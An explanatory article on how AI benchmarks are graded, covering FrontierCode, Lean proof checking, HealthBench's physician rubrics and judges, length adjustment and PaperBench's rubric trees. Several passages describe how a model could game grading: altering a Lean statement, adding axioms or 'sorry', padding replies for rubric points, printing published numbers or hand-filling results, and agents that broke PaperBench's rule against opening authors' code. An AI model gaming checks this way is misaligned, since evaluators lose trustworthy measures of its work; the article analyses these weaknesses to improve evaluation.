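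Cognition also found that code accepted by a project isn't always a reliable reference solution. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the stored solution differs from the project's original change, often because reviewers found subtle faults in the original. An AI agent auditing the tasks found a security hole in one project's own code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led FrontierCode 2.0 with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the benchmark's previous version. The harder tasks separated the models much more clearly, with Kimi K3 falling from 44.2% to 17.7%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a higher score of 49.1% for Fable, against 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The effort settings differed, with Fable at "Xhigh" and Carbon at "Medium". Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable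 scored lower at its maximum effort setting, where a task cost $44.70 on average.

A score of 49.1% is an average, not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. Patches that miss a blocker score zero and the others score at most 100%, so the share that clears every blocker is at least 49.1%. It is harder to say how much of the remaining gap comes from the models and how much from criteria that reject good work. Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, which also makes the tasks hard for outsiders to audit. On its *FrontierCode 1.1* page, Epoch AI labels that version "Not enough info".

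### Any valid proof will do

Tests can only sample a program's behaviour, but a proof covers every case, and software can check every step of it. Lean is a widely used proof checker. Someone first writes the theorem in Lean's unambiguous formal language, and then a person or a model writes the proof. A small program at Lean's core checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the basic axioms or results already proved, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

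Proof checkers make long proofs much easier to grade. A judge will occasionally object to a correct step, and these errors add up over a long proof, whereas a proof checker applies the same rules to every step.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In Lean, the statement looks like this:

```lean
theorem fermat (n a b c : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n)
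    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The first two lines introduce four natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and set conditions on them. The last line is the claim. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalised the proof of this theorem in 30 hours, meaning they wrote it in a form a computer can check. Andrew Wiles completed the first proof in the 1990s, but a proof checker doesn't need to compare a proof with his or anyone else's. If a model found the short proof that Fermat said he had, the checker would accept it too, even though no such proof is known.

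People still have to state the right theorem. If someone left out the condition that a is positive, the statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and even a perfect solver would fail to prove it. If someone typed `a < 0` instead of `0 < a`, the statement would be true only because no natural number is below zero. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and the model would get full marks without proving the intended theorem.

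Less obvious mistakes come from Lean's conventions. With natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0, because the result can't be negative, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula may therefore mean something different in Lean from what a mathematician would expect. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because it needs only addition, powers and comparison. A theorem from current research may depend on dozens of specialised definitions, and an expert has to check that each one means what it should.

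The grader must also check that the model proved the theorem it was given. A model could change the statement, add a convenient axiom or use `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Software can catch all three by comparing the statement with the original and listing the axioms the proof uses.

The same method works for programs if someone states exactly what the program should do with every permitted input. No one could then prove Program C correct, because it fails on decimals, or Program A, because it fails on very large numbers. Writing such a statement is much harder for a whole web framework than for a median function, so benchmarks for large software projects still rely mostly on tests.

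### Work a computer can check

Execution-based checking suits tasks where a computer can observe the result and someone can state the requirements precisely enough to test. Bug fixes, file conversions and formal proofs often qualify. So does work judged on speed or cost, because a computer can measure both.

Cognition quotes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, that combines a stored standard with a measurement. The model has to rebuild part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, so that it runs at least 5,000 times as fast. The grader compares the new program's results with those of NetworkX, then times the program. A program that corrected a mistake in NetworkX could therefore lose marks. The measured speed doesn't depend on what anyone expected, so the timer would record a program that ran 50,000 times as fast. The pass mark of 5,000 hides that difference,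 which a benchmark could show by reporting the speed itself.

Other work can be checked only partly by running it. A program can test whether two physics formulas are equal, but one of them has to be a stored reference answer. PaperBench runs the code that a model writes to replicate a research paper, but needs a rubric to grade the replication. A computer can confirm that a spreadsheet opens and its totals add up, but not that the accountant chose the right figures. A doctor's reply to a worried patient can't be run at all, so someone has to write down what a good reply should contain.

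## Rubrics written by experts: HealthBench

For HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in May 2025, physicians wrote criteria for what a good reply should contain in each of 5,000 health conversations. Each conversation ends with a message from a member of the public or a health professional, which the model has to answer. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Some of the conversations were generated automatically, and others came from people trying to expose models' weaknesses.

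Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public reimplementation, gives the number of physicians as 262, from 60 countries. It also reports that 39% of the criteria measure completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context (such as asking for missing information), 8% communication and 4% following instructions.

For each criterion separately, a judge (GPT-4.1 in the original version) reads the conversation and the reply, then marks the criterion met or not met. It never compares the reply with a stored one, so two replies with no sentence in common can both get full marks.

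### From criteria to a score

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A negative criterion describes something a good reply avoids, so a reply that "meets" it loses points. The score for one conversation is

score = points earned / total of all positive points

One conversation in Inspect Evals' documentation is with a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. Suppose the rubric had four criteria and a model's reply got these marks:

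| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the signs of low blood sugar and what to do about them | +10 | met | +10 |
| Responds to her fear of needles | +7 | not met | 0 |
| Tells her to agree any change of dose with her doctor | +5 | met | +5 |
| Invents details of her medical history | −8 | met | −8 |

The reply earns 7 of the 22 positive points, or 32%. Without the invented details it would have earned 15 of 22, or 68%. A reply that only invented details would score −36%. HealthBench allows negative scores for single conversations but does not let the final average fall below zero.

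HealthBench also comes in two smaller versions. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that strong models handled badly. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 general criteria that several physicians agreed on, such as recognising an emergency.

### Physicians who disagree about a verdict

To test the judge, OpenAI had physicians mark replies against those 34 criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the results in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (February 2026). The data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Almost all cases had verdicts from exactly two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

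The judge, GPT-4.1, did about as well as the physicians. Its macro F1 was 0.709, and the physicians' ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the topic. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the two kinds of verdict, "met" and "not met". A judge that always answered "met" would agree with the 77% of verdicts that were "met", but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

Borgohain and Mariathas then found that the choice of criterion explained 15.8% of the variance in the verdicts and the choice of physician 2.4%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Few physicians were consistently harsh or lenient, so replacing the strictest ones would hardly help.

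The 81.8% is easily mistaken for pure disagreement. The statistical model had no term for the individual reply, so the figure also contains real differences between replies that meet a criterion and replies that don't. The split rate allows a rough separation. With two physicians per case and a pass rate p of 0.77, disagreement accounts for this share of the variance:

(0.225 / 2) / (p × (1 − p)) = 0.1125 / 0.177 ≈ 64%

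About three-quarters of the unexplained part is therefore disagreement among physicians, and the rest is differences between replies that physicians agreed on. The 64% also implies a kappa of about 0.36, which is low for a test whose verdicts are supposed to come from shared professional knowledge.

Missing information seems to be one cause of disagreement. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the user had left out something important or phrased the request ambiguously. They split on 13.2% where nothing was uncertain, and on 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain but the conversation was clear. Adding the missing details would probably reduce disagreement, but some conversations omit them on purpose to test whether the model asks for them. This distinction explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from physicians who would mark the same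 reply differently on another day, but none of them marked the same case twice, so this can't be measured.

### How small a difference is too small?

Random disagreements partly cancel out over thousands of criteria. Suppose physicians marked all 5,000 conversations in place of the judge, split on every criterion as often as they did in this study, and disagreed independently each time. The marking alone would then give the gap between two models' scores a margin of error of less than half a point.

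The margin is larger on smaller benchmarks. HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI benchmark for clinicians' use of AI, has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria, or about two per conversation. Under the same assumptions, its margin is nearly 3 points. This calculation weights the criteria equally and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of conversations. The true split rate could also differ, because the physicians marked 34 general criteria, while most HealthBench criteria are specific to one conversation.

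Systematic differences between graders don't cancel out. Inspect Evals reran the full benchmark with GPT-4o mini as the judge instead of GPT-4.1. GPT-4o still scored 32%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 16% to 22%, which narrowed the gap between them from 16 points to 10. A lead of two or three points therefore means little unless the same judge graded both models, and even then another judge might reverse it.

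### Faults in the physicians' criteria

Physicians can also agree on a verdict when the criterion is badly written. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had language models check each criterion and rubric in HealthBench Professional for such faults. By majority vote of five models, 55.9% of the criteria were too rigid or measured the wrong thing, and 11.3% combined several requirements that should have been separate. In 89.1% of conversations, the rubric left out something the user's request called for.

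If the figure for missing criteria is roughly right, a better reply will often contain something useful that earns no points. But the models' classifications are weak evidence, because they seldom agreed on which criteria were faulty (the average kappa was between 0.08 and 0.30 for each type of fault) and no physician checked them.

The study's test of combined criteria is stronger because it doesn't depend on those classifications. Many criteria in HealthBench Professional ask for "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". If a 6-point criterion asks for at least one of three warnings, a reply with one warning gets all 6 points. Dixit and Hosseini split these combined criteria into equal parts and had the same judge mark the same replies again. The example becomes three criteria of 2 points each, so the reply with one warning gets 2 points. Splitting an "all of the following"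 criterion has the opposite effect. The score of a reply with two of the three warnings rises from 0 to 4.

Scores moved in both directions, as predicted. In conversations with an "at least one" criterion, splitting lowered the average by 8 to 16 points, depending on the model and the judge. Over the whole benchmark, splitting both kinds lowered the scores of six models by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and their order stayed the same. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to this fault, but the score partly depends on how the physicians laid out their lists. The split version is not always fairer, because the original criterion is right when any one of three warnings is enough to protect the patient.

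### Points for longer answers

A rubric that lists ten things to mention tends to favour a reply that mentions more things. OpenAI acknowledges this in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which warns that developers can use long answers to raise scores without making the answers more useful or safer. OpenAI therefore adjusts its scores for length:

adjusted score = raw score − k × (length in characters − 2,000) / 500

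A reply of 2,000 characters, roughly 330 words, keeps its score. Longer replies lose points and shorter ones gain them. OpenAI estimated k by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and measuring how much the scores rose with length. The value is different for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | k, points per 500 characters | GPT-5.5 Instant, adjusted | GPT-5.6 Sol, raw | GPT-5.6 Sol, mean length | GPT-5.6 Sol, adjusted |
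|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 51.4 | 52.1 | 1,514 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 22.9 | 27.1 | 1,450 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 94.7 | 95.3 | 1,511 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 38.4 | 56.6 | 2,894 | 54.0 |

These scores are for the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in August 2026. On HealthBench Professional, its replies were 894 characters over the neutral length, which lowers its score by 1.47 × 894 / 500, or 2.6 points. On HealthBench Hard, its replies were 550 characters under the neutral length, which raises its score by 4.3 points.

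Response length affects scores fifteen times as much on the full HealthBench as on the Consensus version. One explanation is that a short reply can cover the essentials that several physicians agreed on, while a longer one also earns points on the other criteria in the full rubric. Scores on the Consensus version are also close to 100, so they have little room to rise.

Length may also explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on HealthBench than GPT-5-thinking, a model from 2025. Sol is unlikely to know less medicine, but its unadjusted score of 52.1 is 15 points lower. A chart from OpenAI gives unadjusted scores of 32.0 for GPT-4o, 59.8 for o3 and 67.2 for GPT-5-thinking. At 2.99 points per 500 characters, the whole difference would be accounted for if GPT-5-thinking's replies were about 2,500 characters longer than Sol's. The models may also have run at different effort settings.

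Scores from other developers often leave out the adjustment for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the Korean company NAVER, used GPT-5-mini as the judge. On HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 scored 69.2 with its reasoning mode on, GPT-5.6 Sol 66.5 and NAVER's own much smaller model 59.2. On HealthBench Hard, NAVER's model came first with 51.5, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 42.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 36.1, but the adjustment changes the order. It also lowered the HealthBench Hard score of an experimental version of NAVER's model from 56.2 to 3.8, which at OpenAI's rate means replies of about 8,700 characters.

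The adjustment removes the average benefit of length, but it does not distinguish padding from useful detail. A long answer about a rare drug interaction loses points for its length even when a clinician needs that length. The adjustment also assumes that length helps every model as much as it helped the OpenAI models used to estimate k. It does stop developers from gaining points just by making every reply longer, provided the extra text earns no more points than usual. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, applies the adjustment to each of 4,200 grades per model and limits only the final average to the permitted range. Limiting each grade first would remove penalties from replies that already scored near zero.

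### Physicians graded on physicians' criteria

OpenAI introduced HealthBench Professional in April 2026, together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot with medical search. The conversations cover consultations, documentation and medical research. OpenAI also had physicians write replies, with unlimited time and access to the web, and graded them on the same rubrics as the models' replies. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the results:

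| Source of the replies | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, but replies written by physicians score only 43.7 on them, and a model can score 15 points higher. A rubric written by experts can therefore rate a model's answer above the answers that experts in the same field write. If OpenAI had used the physicians' replies as reference answers instead, those replies would have scored 100 by definition, and a model could at best have matched them.

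Whether those answers are better medicine is a separate question. One reason to think they are is that a physician writing a rubric can consider one requirement at a time, and other physicians can add what is missing, whereas a physician writing a reply has to remember everything at once. The choice of conversations also makes the result more impressive, because it should have hurt the models more than the physicians. About a third of the conversations came from physicians who were trying to make models fail, and OpenAI gave the hardest ones extra weight.

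A comparison that didn't use these rubrics gives better evidence. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, again with unlimited time and web access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with replies from several models, reviewing 3,500 replies in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every quality it considered, including accuracy, and found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed. These were not the HealthBench Professional conversations, and the reviewers may have recognised a chatbot's style, but a rubric's list of points can't explain their preference.

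The original HealthBench gives more support to the view that rubrics reward completeness and a chatbot's way of writing. According to Inspect Evals, physicians without AI scored 13% on it, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, scored 16%. The two figures may cover different conversations. The physicians' lower score is more likely to come from writing short replies that dealt with the main problem than from having less medical skill. In the insulin example, a doctor who explained low blood sugar well and stopped there would get 10 of 22 points, or 45%.

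OpenAI also asked physicians to improve replies written by models. The physicians' versions scored 31% when they started with replies from September 2024 models, and 48% when they started with replies from April 2025 models, which scored 49% on their own. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* notes that physicians had been able to improve the older models' replies. The physicians presumably knew about as much medicine with a draft as without one, so much of the rise from 13% to 48% must have come from the draft. Some of that was probably length and layout, and some may have been facts the physicians would otherwise have forgotten.

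Length alone is unlikely to explain the full 15.3 points on HealthBench Professional. At 1.47 points per 500 characters, ChatGPT for Clinicians' replies would have to be about 5,200 characters longer than the physicians' to account for the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol's replies to the same conversations average only 2,894 characters in total. But OpenAI measured that rate on models, and a very brief human reply might lose points faster than that.

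The judge is another reason for caution. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* notes that OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade HealthBench Professional, so the judge and the winning system shared an underlying model. OpenAI also built the benchmark. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges tend to pass their own mistakes. Specific criteria leave less room for this than an overall verdict does. Most of the lead over the physicians is specific to ChatGPT for Clinicians. GPT-5.4 by itself was only 4.4 points ahead of them, not much more than the nearly 3-point margin from disagreement over verdicts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.1 points ahead.

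Both explanations are probably partly right. The physicians' panel makes it hard to attribute the models' lead entirely to the form of the rubrics, and the 13% makes it hard to treat a physician's score as a measure of medical skill. A fairer test would ask physicians to write replies as complete as a chatbot's and have judges from several companies grade them. The result also shows that a rubric can recognise a better reply than its writers produced themselves, although even the best possible reply earns points only for what they thought to include.

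### Tying criteria to medical evidence

A criterion that a physician includes may also be wrong. HealthBench's criteria rest on physicians' judgement, and evidence-based medicine treats an individual expert's opinion as weak evidence, well below a good clinical trial or a systematic review of several trials. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a 2025 critique by Mutisya and colleagues, who argue that relying on expert opinion instead of clinical guidelines may make disagreement worse. A guideline is a set of recommendations from a medical body, usually with a grade for the strength of the evidence behind each one. A reader who doubts a criterion can look up the recommendation behind it only if the criterion is based on a guideline.

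Opinions and guidelines also vary by country. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of 2,500 cases with 30 physician-written criteria each, points out that HealthBench is written in English and does not cover guidelines specific to China. A reply that follows Chinese practice could therefore lose points under a rubric based on another country's practice.

*GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) bases its criteria on a clinical guideline instead of a panel of physicians. An AI agent turned the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guideline for the most common type of lung cancer, along with related evidence, into 92 questions with 1,691 criteria. The agent searches the evidence, writes a full answer and extracts criteria from it with citations. Positive criteria are grouped into "must have", "should have" and "nice to have". Negative criteria range from near misses to errors that could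 seriously harm a patient, and a single error of the most serious kind fails the whole reply. Agreement with clinicians' judgement was 90%, with a kappa of 0.77.

The questions range from facts in the guideline to cases where the evidence is thin or conflicting. GPT-5's average fell from 0.72 on the factual questions to 0.45 on the uncertain ones, of which there were only seven. The drop may mean that the model reasons poorly under uncertainty. It could also partly reflect weaker criteria, because the guideline gives the least support for the criteria on the uncertain questions.

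A more thorough version, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November 2026. Physicians in China wrote its 1,536 items and 6,411 criteria, and linked every criterion that contains a medical claim to a specific passage in a specific edition of a guideline, textbook or similar source. An AI agent looked for mismatches, and physicians then checked that the passage applied to the patient in question. Guidance for adults, for example, can't justify a criterion about a child. When a medical body revises a guideline, the developers can find every criterion that depends on it, although they have not yet tried this with a real revision.

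The benchmark has three kinds of items. All ten models tested scored at least 97.5% on multiple-choice questions about guidelines. On written cases that stated the question and supplied the necessary facts, they earned between 29% and 66% of the points. On real laboratory reports, where the model had to identify the problem first, they earned between 18% and 45%.

Narrower criteria seem to make marking more consistent. On a sample of 1,296 verdicts, the judge's macro F1 against the majority of three physicians was 0.930. Individual physicians averaged 0.904 against their colleagues, and their average kappa was 0.81. These figures are far above HealthBench's, but the comparison is loose because all the replies came from one model, the sample covered only laboratory reports, and a fourth physician settled disagreements in the comparisons between physicians.

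Tying criteria to sources also creates a new way for a correct answer to lose points. Some criteria require the reply to state the relevant rule and name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt asks only for an interpretation of the case. On laboratory reports, models earned on average 16.5% of the points for finding and naming the evidence but 36.6% for applying it correctly. Zhao and colleagues defend the requirement on the grounds that doctors can check advice more easily when it names its source. They also acknowledge that a reply based on equivalent international guidance may have received no credit.

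Guidelines change because someone finds a better treatment. Until the next edition includes it, a model that recommends the better treatment will fail a criterion tied to the old treatment. HealthBench's physicians could give the model the points if they had read the trial that supports the new treatment.

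## Rubrics arranged as a tree: PaperBench

PaperBench also ties its criteria to a published source. Each rubric is based on a single research paper, which an AI agent has to replicate. OpenAI released the benchmark in April 2025 (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). It uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading conference in the field.

The agent, a language model that can write files and run commands, gets the paper and a list of clarifications from its authors. It has to write the code for the paper's main experiments from scratch and run them, which would take an expert at least several days. The agent may search the web but may not open the authors' own code or anyone else's replication. The developers found 10 violations in 646 runs and gave those runs a score of zero. The agent hands in its code with a script, `reproduce.sh`, that reruns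 everything. It doesn't see the rubric, so it has to work out from the paper what matters.

### Scoring a tree

PaperBench's rubrics each have between 69 and 1,963 criteria arranged as a tree, whereas a HealthBench rubric is a flat list of about ten. The root of the tree is the statement that the agent has replicated the paper. Its branches are the paper's main contributions, which divide into smaller and smaller requirements. Only the leaves at the ends of the branches are graded pass or fail, and there are 8,316 of them across all the rubrics.

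Two engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors then corrected it. The whole process took several weeks per paper. The rubric writers kept dividing each requirement until an expert who knew the paper could check each part in under 15 minutes. OpenAI approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part.

Every item in the tree has a weight relative to its siblings. A very small tree could look like this:

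```
Paper replicated                              0.67
├── New method (weight 2)                     0.5
│   ├── Code written (weight 1)               pass
│   └── Training completed (weight 1)         fail
└── Older method, for comparison (weight 1)   1
    └── Code written (weight 1)               pass
```

The grader works upwards from the leaves. The new method has one pass and one fail of equal weight, so it scores 0.5. The older method scores 1. The root is the weighted average of the two branches:

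score = (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / (2 + 1) = 0.67

If the developers replaced "Training completed" with a hundred separate training runs, those hundred leaves would share its weight, and the new method would still count for two-thirds of the score. In a flat list with equal points, the hundred runs would account for most of the score. This matters for a paper on neural networks that solve physics equations, whose rubric has 1,963 leaves, nearly a quarter of all leaves in the benchmark. Of these, 1,815 only check that code ran. The paper still counts for one-twentieth of the final score, which is the average over the 20 papers.

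The weights are meant to show how important a requirement is, regardless of how hard it is to meet. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid.

### Code, runs and results

The leaves come in three types. The examples here are shortened from leaves for a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget after an update:

| Leaf type | Number | Example | A fault it can catch |
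|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | 3,674 | The agent has written code that generates a model's predictions on a test set and marks them | A missing or incorrect part of the method |
| Execution | 4,076 | The evaluation has run in every configuration and recorded the scores | Code that looks right but crashes or never runs |
| Result Match | 566 | Removing one term from the method lowers the average score in every setup | Code that runs but gives results unlike the paper's |

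Before grading, the developers copy the agent's work to a fresh machine and run `reproduce.sh`. This exposes programs that depend on something the agent installed earlier and forgot to include. It also keeps the agent from getting credit for a results file it filled in by hand, because for Result Match leaves the judge looks only at results the rerun produced. The rerun is weaker protection against a program that prints the published number, because the rerun would print it again and the judge sees no source code except `reproduce.sh` when grading these leaves. Such a program should still fail the Code Development leaves.

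The two leaf types other than Result Match give credit for partial progress. Result Match leaves would be enough in principle, because replicating a paper means matching its results, but the agents of early 2025 matched almost none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.7% on these leaves and OpenAI's o1 scored 0.0%. A test of results alone would therefore have given almost the same score to a model that wrote a third of the code and one that wrote none.

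Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 35.4% on Code Development, 1.8% on Execution and 21.0% overall, so Code Development must carry somewhat more than half the weight. An agent could therefore score above 50% with flawless code that never ran.

Code Development leaves alone aren't enough, because graders can't reliably tell whether a large program is correct by reading it. OpenAI does offer a cheaper version of the benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, that skips the rerun and grades only the code. For o1, the correlation between the two scores was 0.48, so the code-only score accounts for about 23% (0.48 squared) of the variation in the full score. The correlation is weak because writing the parts of an experiment is a different skill from getting them to work together. An agent can write every part and still fail all the Execution and Result Match leaves because the script crashes near the start.

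### Testing the judge

An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so a language model does most of the grading. For each leaf separately, this judge reads the paper, the requirement and the relevant files, then explains its verdict. If the files are too long to read at once, it ranks them by relevance and reads only the top ten. It has instructions to treat anything it can't find as missing, so it could fail a requirement that was met by code in a lower-ranked file.

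To test the judge, Starace and colleagues had experts grade attempts at five papers leaf by leaf, then compared the experts' verdicts with the judge's. They report agreement as F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that the experts also passed) and recall (the share of the experts' passes that the judge also passed).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the experts pass 40 leaves out of 100, and the judge passes 50, including 35 of those 40. Precision is 35/50, or 0.70, recall is 35/40, or 0.875, and F1 is about 0.78. This judge made 15 lenient errors and 5 strict ones, so with equal weights the agent would score 50% instead of 40%. A judge with the same F1 could instead make mostly strict errors and score the agent too low.

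| Judge model | F1 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

OpenAI chose o3-mini as the judge because it was almost as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. A human grader who took 12 hours at $100 an hour would cost $1,200. The test treats the human verdicts as correct and doesn't report how often two experts agree, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between 0.83 and a perfect 1 comes from the judge's errors.

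o3-mini was best on Result Match leaves, with an F1 of 0.94, and worst on Code Development leaves, with 0.72. Comparing a number or a trend with the paper is simpler than deciding from the text of a program whether it does what the paper describes. The code-only version therefore consists entirely of the leaves that the judge grades least reliably. It is much cheaper, though. Grading costs $10 per paper, and the agent doesn't need a graphics processor, the kind of chip that most machine-learning experiments run on. On the full version, 12 hours of o1's work on one paper cost about $400, or $8,000 for all 20 papers before grading.

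### From 21% to 93%

Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the original results with 21.0%, followed by o1 with 13.2%. The other four models scored 6% or less. Most of the models often stopped early, either because they treated the task as finished or because they hit a problem they couldn't solve. When the developers removed the option to stop and told the models to work step by step, o1 rose to 24.4% and overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fell to 16.1%.

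For comparison, eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning attempted four of the papers. Each paper was attempted three times, and after a week only the best attempt continued. On the three papers with 48 hours of work, the best attempts averaged 41.4%, while o1 scored 26.6%. o1 was ahead at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because it uses the best of their three attempts but the average of o1's, and because they could use AI assistants. Even so, they scored only 20.4% on Execution leaves and 8.9% on Result Match leaves, compared with 72.4% on Code Development.

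Later scores are hard to compare with these because developers changed the test. OpenAI switched off web browsing for its o3 and o4-mini models, since information about the papers is available online, and reported 24% for o4-mini, 23% for o1 and 18% for o3. For GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI used ten of the 20 papers, and that model scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model. In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published code-only scores with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge:

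| Model | Code-only score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8% |

In 2025, o1 scored 43.4% on the code-only version with o3-mini as the judge. This version still separates weaker models from stronger ones, but the top three are within about four points of each other, and a different judge could easily change their order. Most of the papers' authors had also published their code, so newer models may have learned some of it in training.

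It is hard to tell from the scores how many of these programs would run and match the paper. Starace and colleagues fitted a line to o1's results (full score = 0.45 × code-only score + 0.05), which would put the full score at about 47% for a code-only score of 93%. That is only a guess for a model so much stronger than o1, because the stronger model may also be much better at getting its code to work.

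Replication still seems difficult on newer benchmarks that grade the result. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) took one result from each of 100 papers and counted an attempt as successful only if the agent's own experiment came close enough to the published number. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers when it had the original code, data and trained model, and on 15% when no code had been released, which is the setting closest to PaperBench's task. The four agents tested were not the strongest available, and like the agents of 2025 they tended to give up early, using on average 29% of their computing budget in failed attempts.

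A stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, also did badly on a strict test. It fully completed 13 of the 93 replication tasks (13.98%) in PaperBenchX, a separate benchmark from the company UniPat AI, according to *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. That figure excludes partial successes, whereas PaperBench gives credit for every leaf. By contrast, agents in CORE-Bench rerun code that authors have already released, and developers have declared that benchmark solved. Its leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, attributes this to Claude Opus 4.5 with an improved setup and to the manual correction of a few grading errors.

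### When the paper is wrong

PaperBench instructs its judge to treat the paper as "the ground truth" for a correct replication. A perfect score therefore means complete agreement with the paper, and the published result serves as a reference answer split across the rubric's hundreds of leaves.

A Result Match leaf can penalise an agent for being right. The leaf in the table passes only if removing one term lowers the average score in every setup. If the paper is wrong and the score rises in one setup, an agent that does the experiment properly will find the rise and fail the leaf. If the leaf carries 2% of the paper's weight, a perfect replication scores 98%, while one that repeats the paper's mistake scores 100%. The loss is smaller than with a single stored answer, because the agent keeps its marks for the code and the runs. The agent is also told that its numbers can differ from the paper's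 by a reasonable margin, but that margin doesn't cover a trend in the opposite direction.

Working with an author lets the developers correct misprints and fill in missing details, but it can't remove mistakes the author doesn't know about. Starace and colleagues don't expect even the authors' own code to earn full marks, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs. If one of those bugs affected a published number, an agent that follows the paper's description correctly will get a different number. Nobody knows how often this happens in the 20 papers. The human experts matched too few results to show whether all the results can be reproduced.

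In a long-running effort cited by Salunkhe and colleagues, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162. The other 93 aren't necessarily wrong, since papers often leave out details that a replication needs. PaperBench's developers rejected papers that didn't describe their methods in enough detail, so its 20 papers are probably easier to reproduce than most.

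Language models can now find many errors in papers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested this on public policy studies. In the part of the test with one error per paper, the best model detected 99% of the errors, up from around 30% for the best models 18 months earlier. Machine-learning experiments may be harder to check because some errors show up only when the code runs. But an agent could realistically be right to contradict a paper, and PaperBench has no leaf for that case.

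With such a leaf, an agent that can't reproduce a result could simply blame the paper, so someone would have to check every such claim. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers of a 2026 ICML replication challenge re-verified every result that an agent claimed to have disproved. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which covers 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences, grades the yes-or-no outcome of each replication along with 3,128 smaller checkpoints. "No" can be the right answer there, provided someone has already established that the claim fails.

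### When the agent has a better method

Many Code Development leaves specify how to do something, which creates a different problem for an agent whose method is better than the paper's. One leaf comes from a paper on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. It requires the agent to sort rewards into 32 bins by rescaling them to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. A reward of 0.5 goes into bin 16, and the highest reward, 1, goes into bin 32. But 32 bins numbered from zero end at 31, so following the instruction literally produces a 33rd bin. A careful agent would put the highest reward into bin 31, and a judge would probably accept that.

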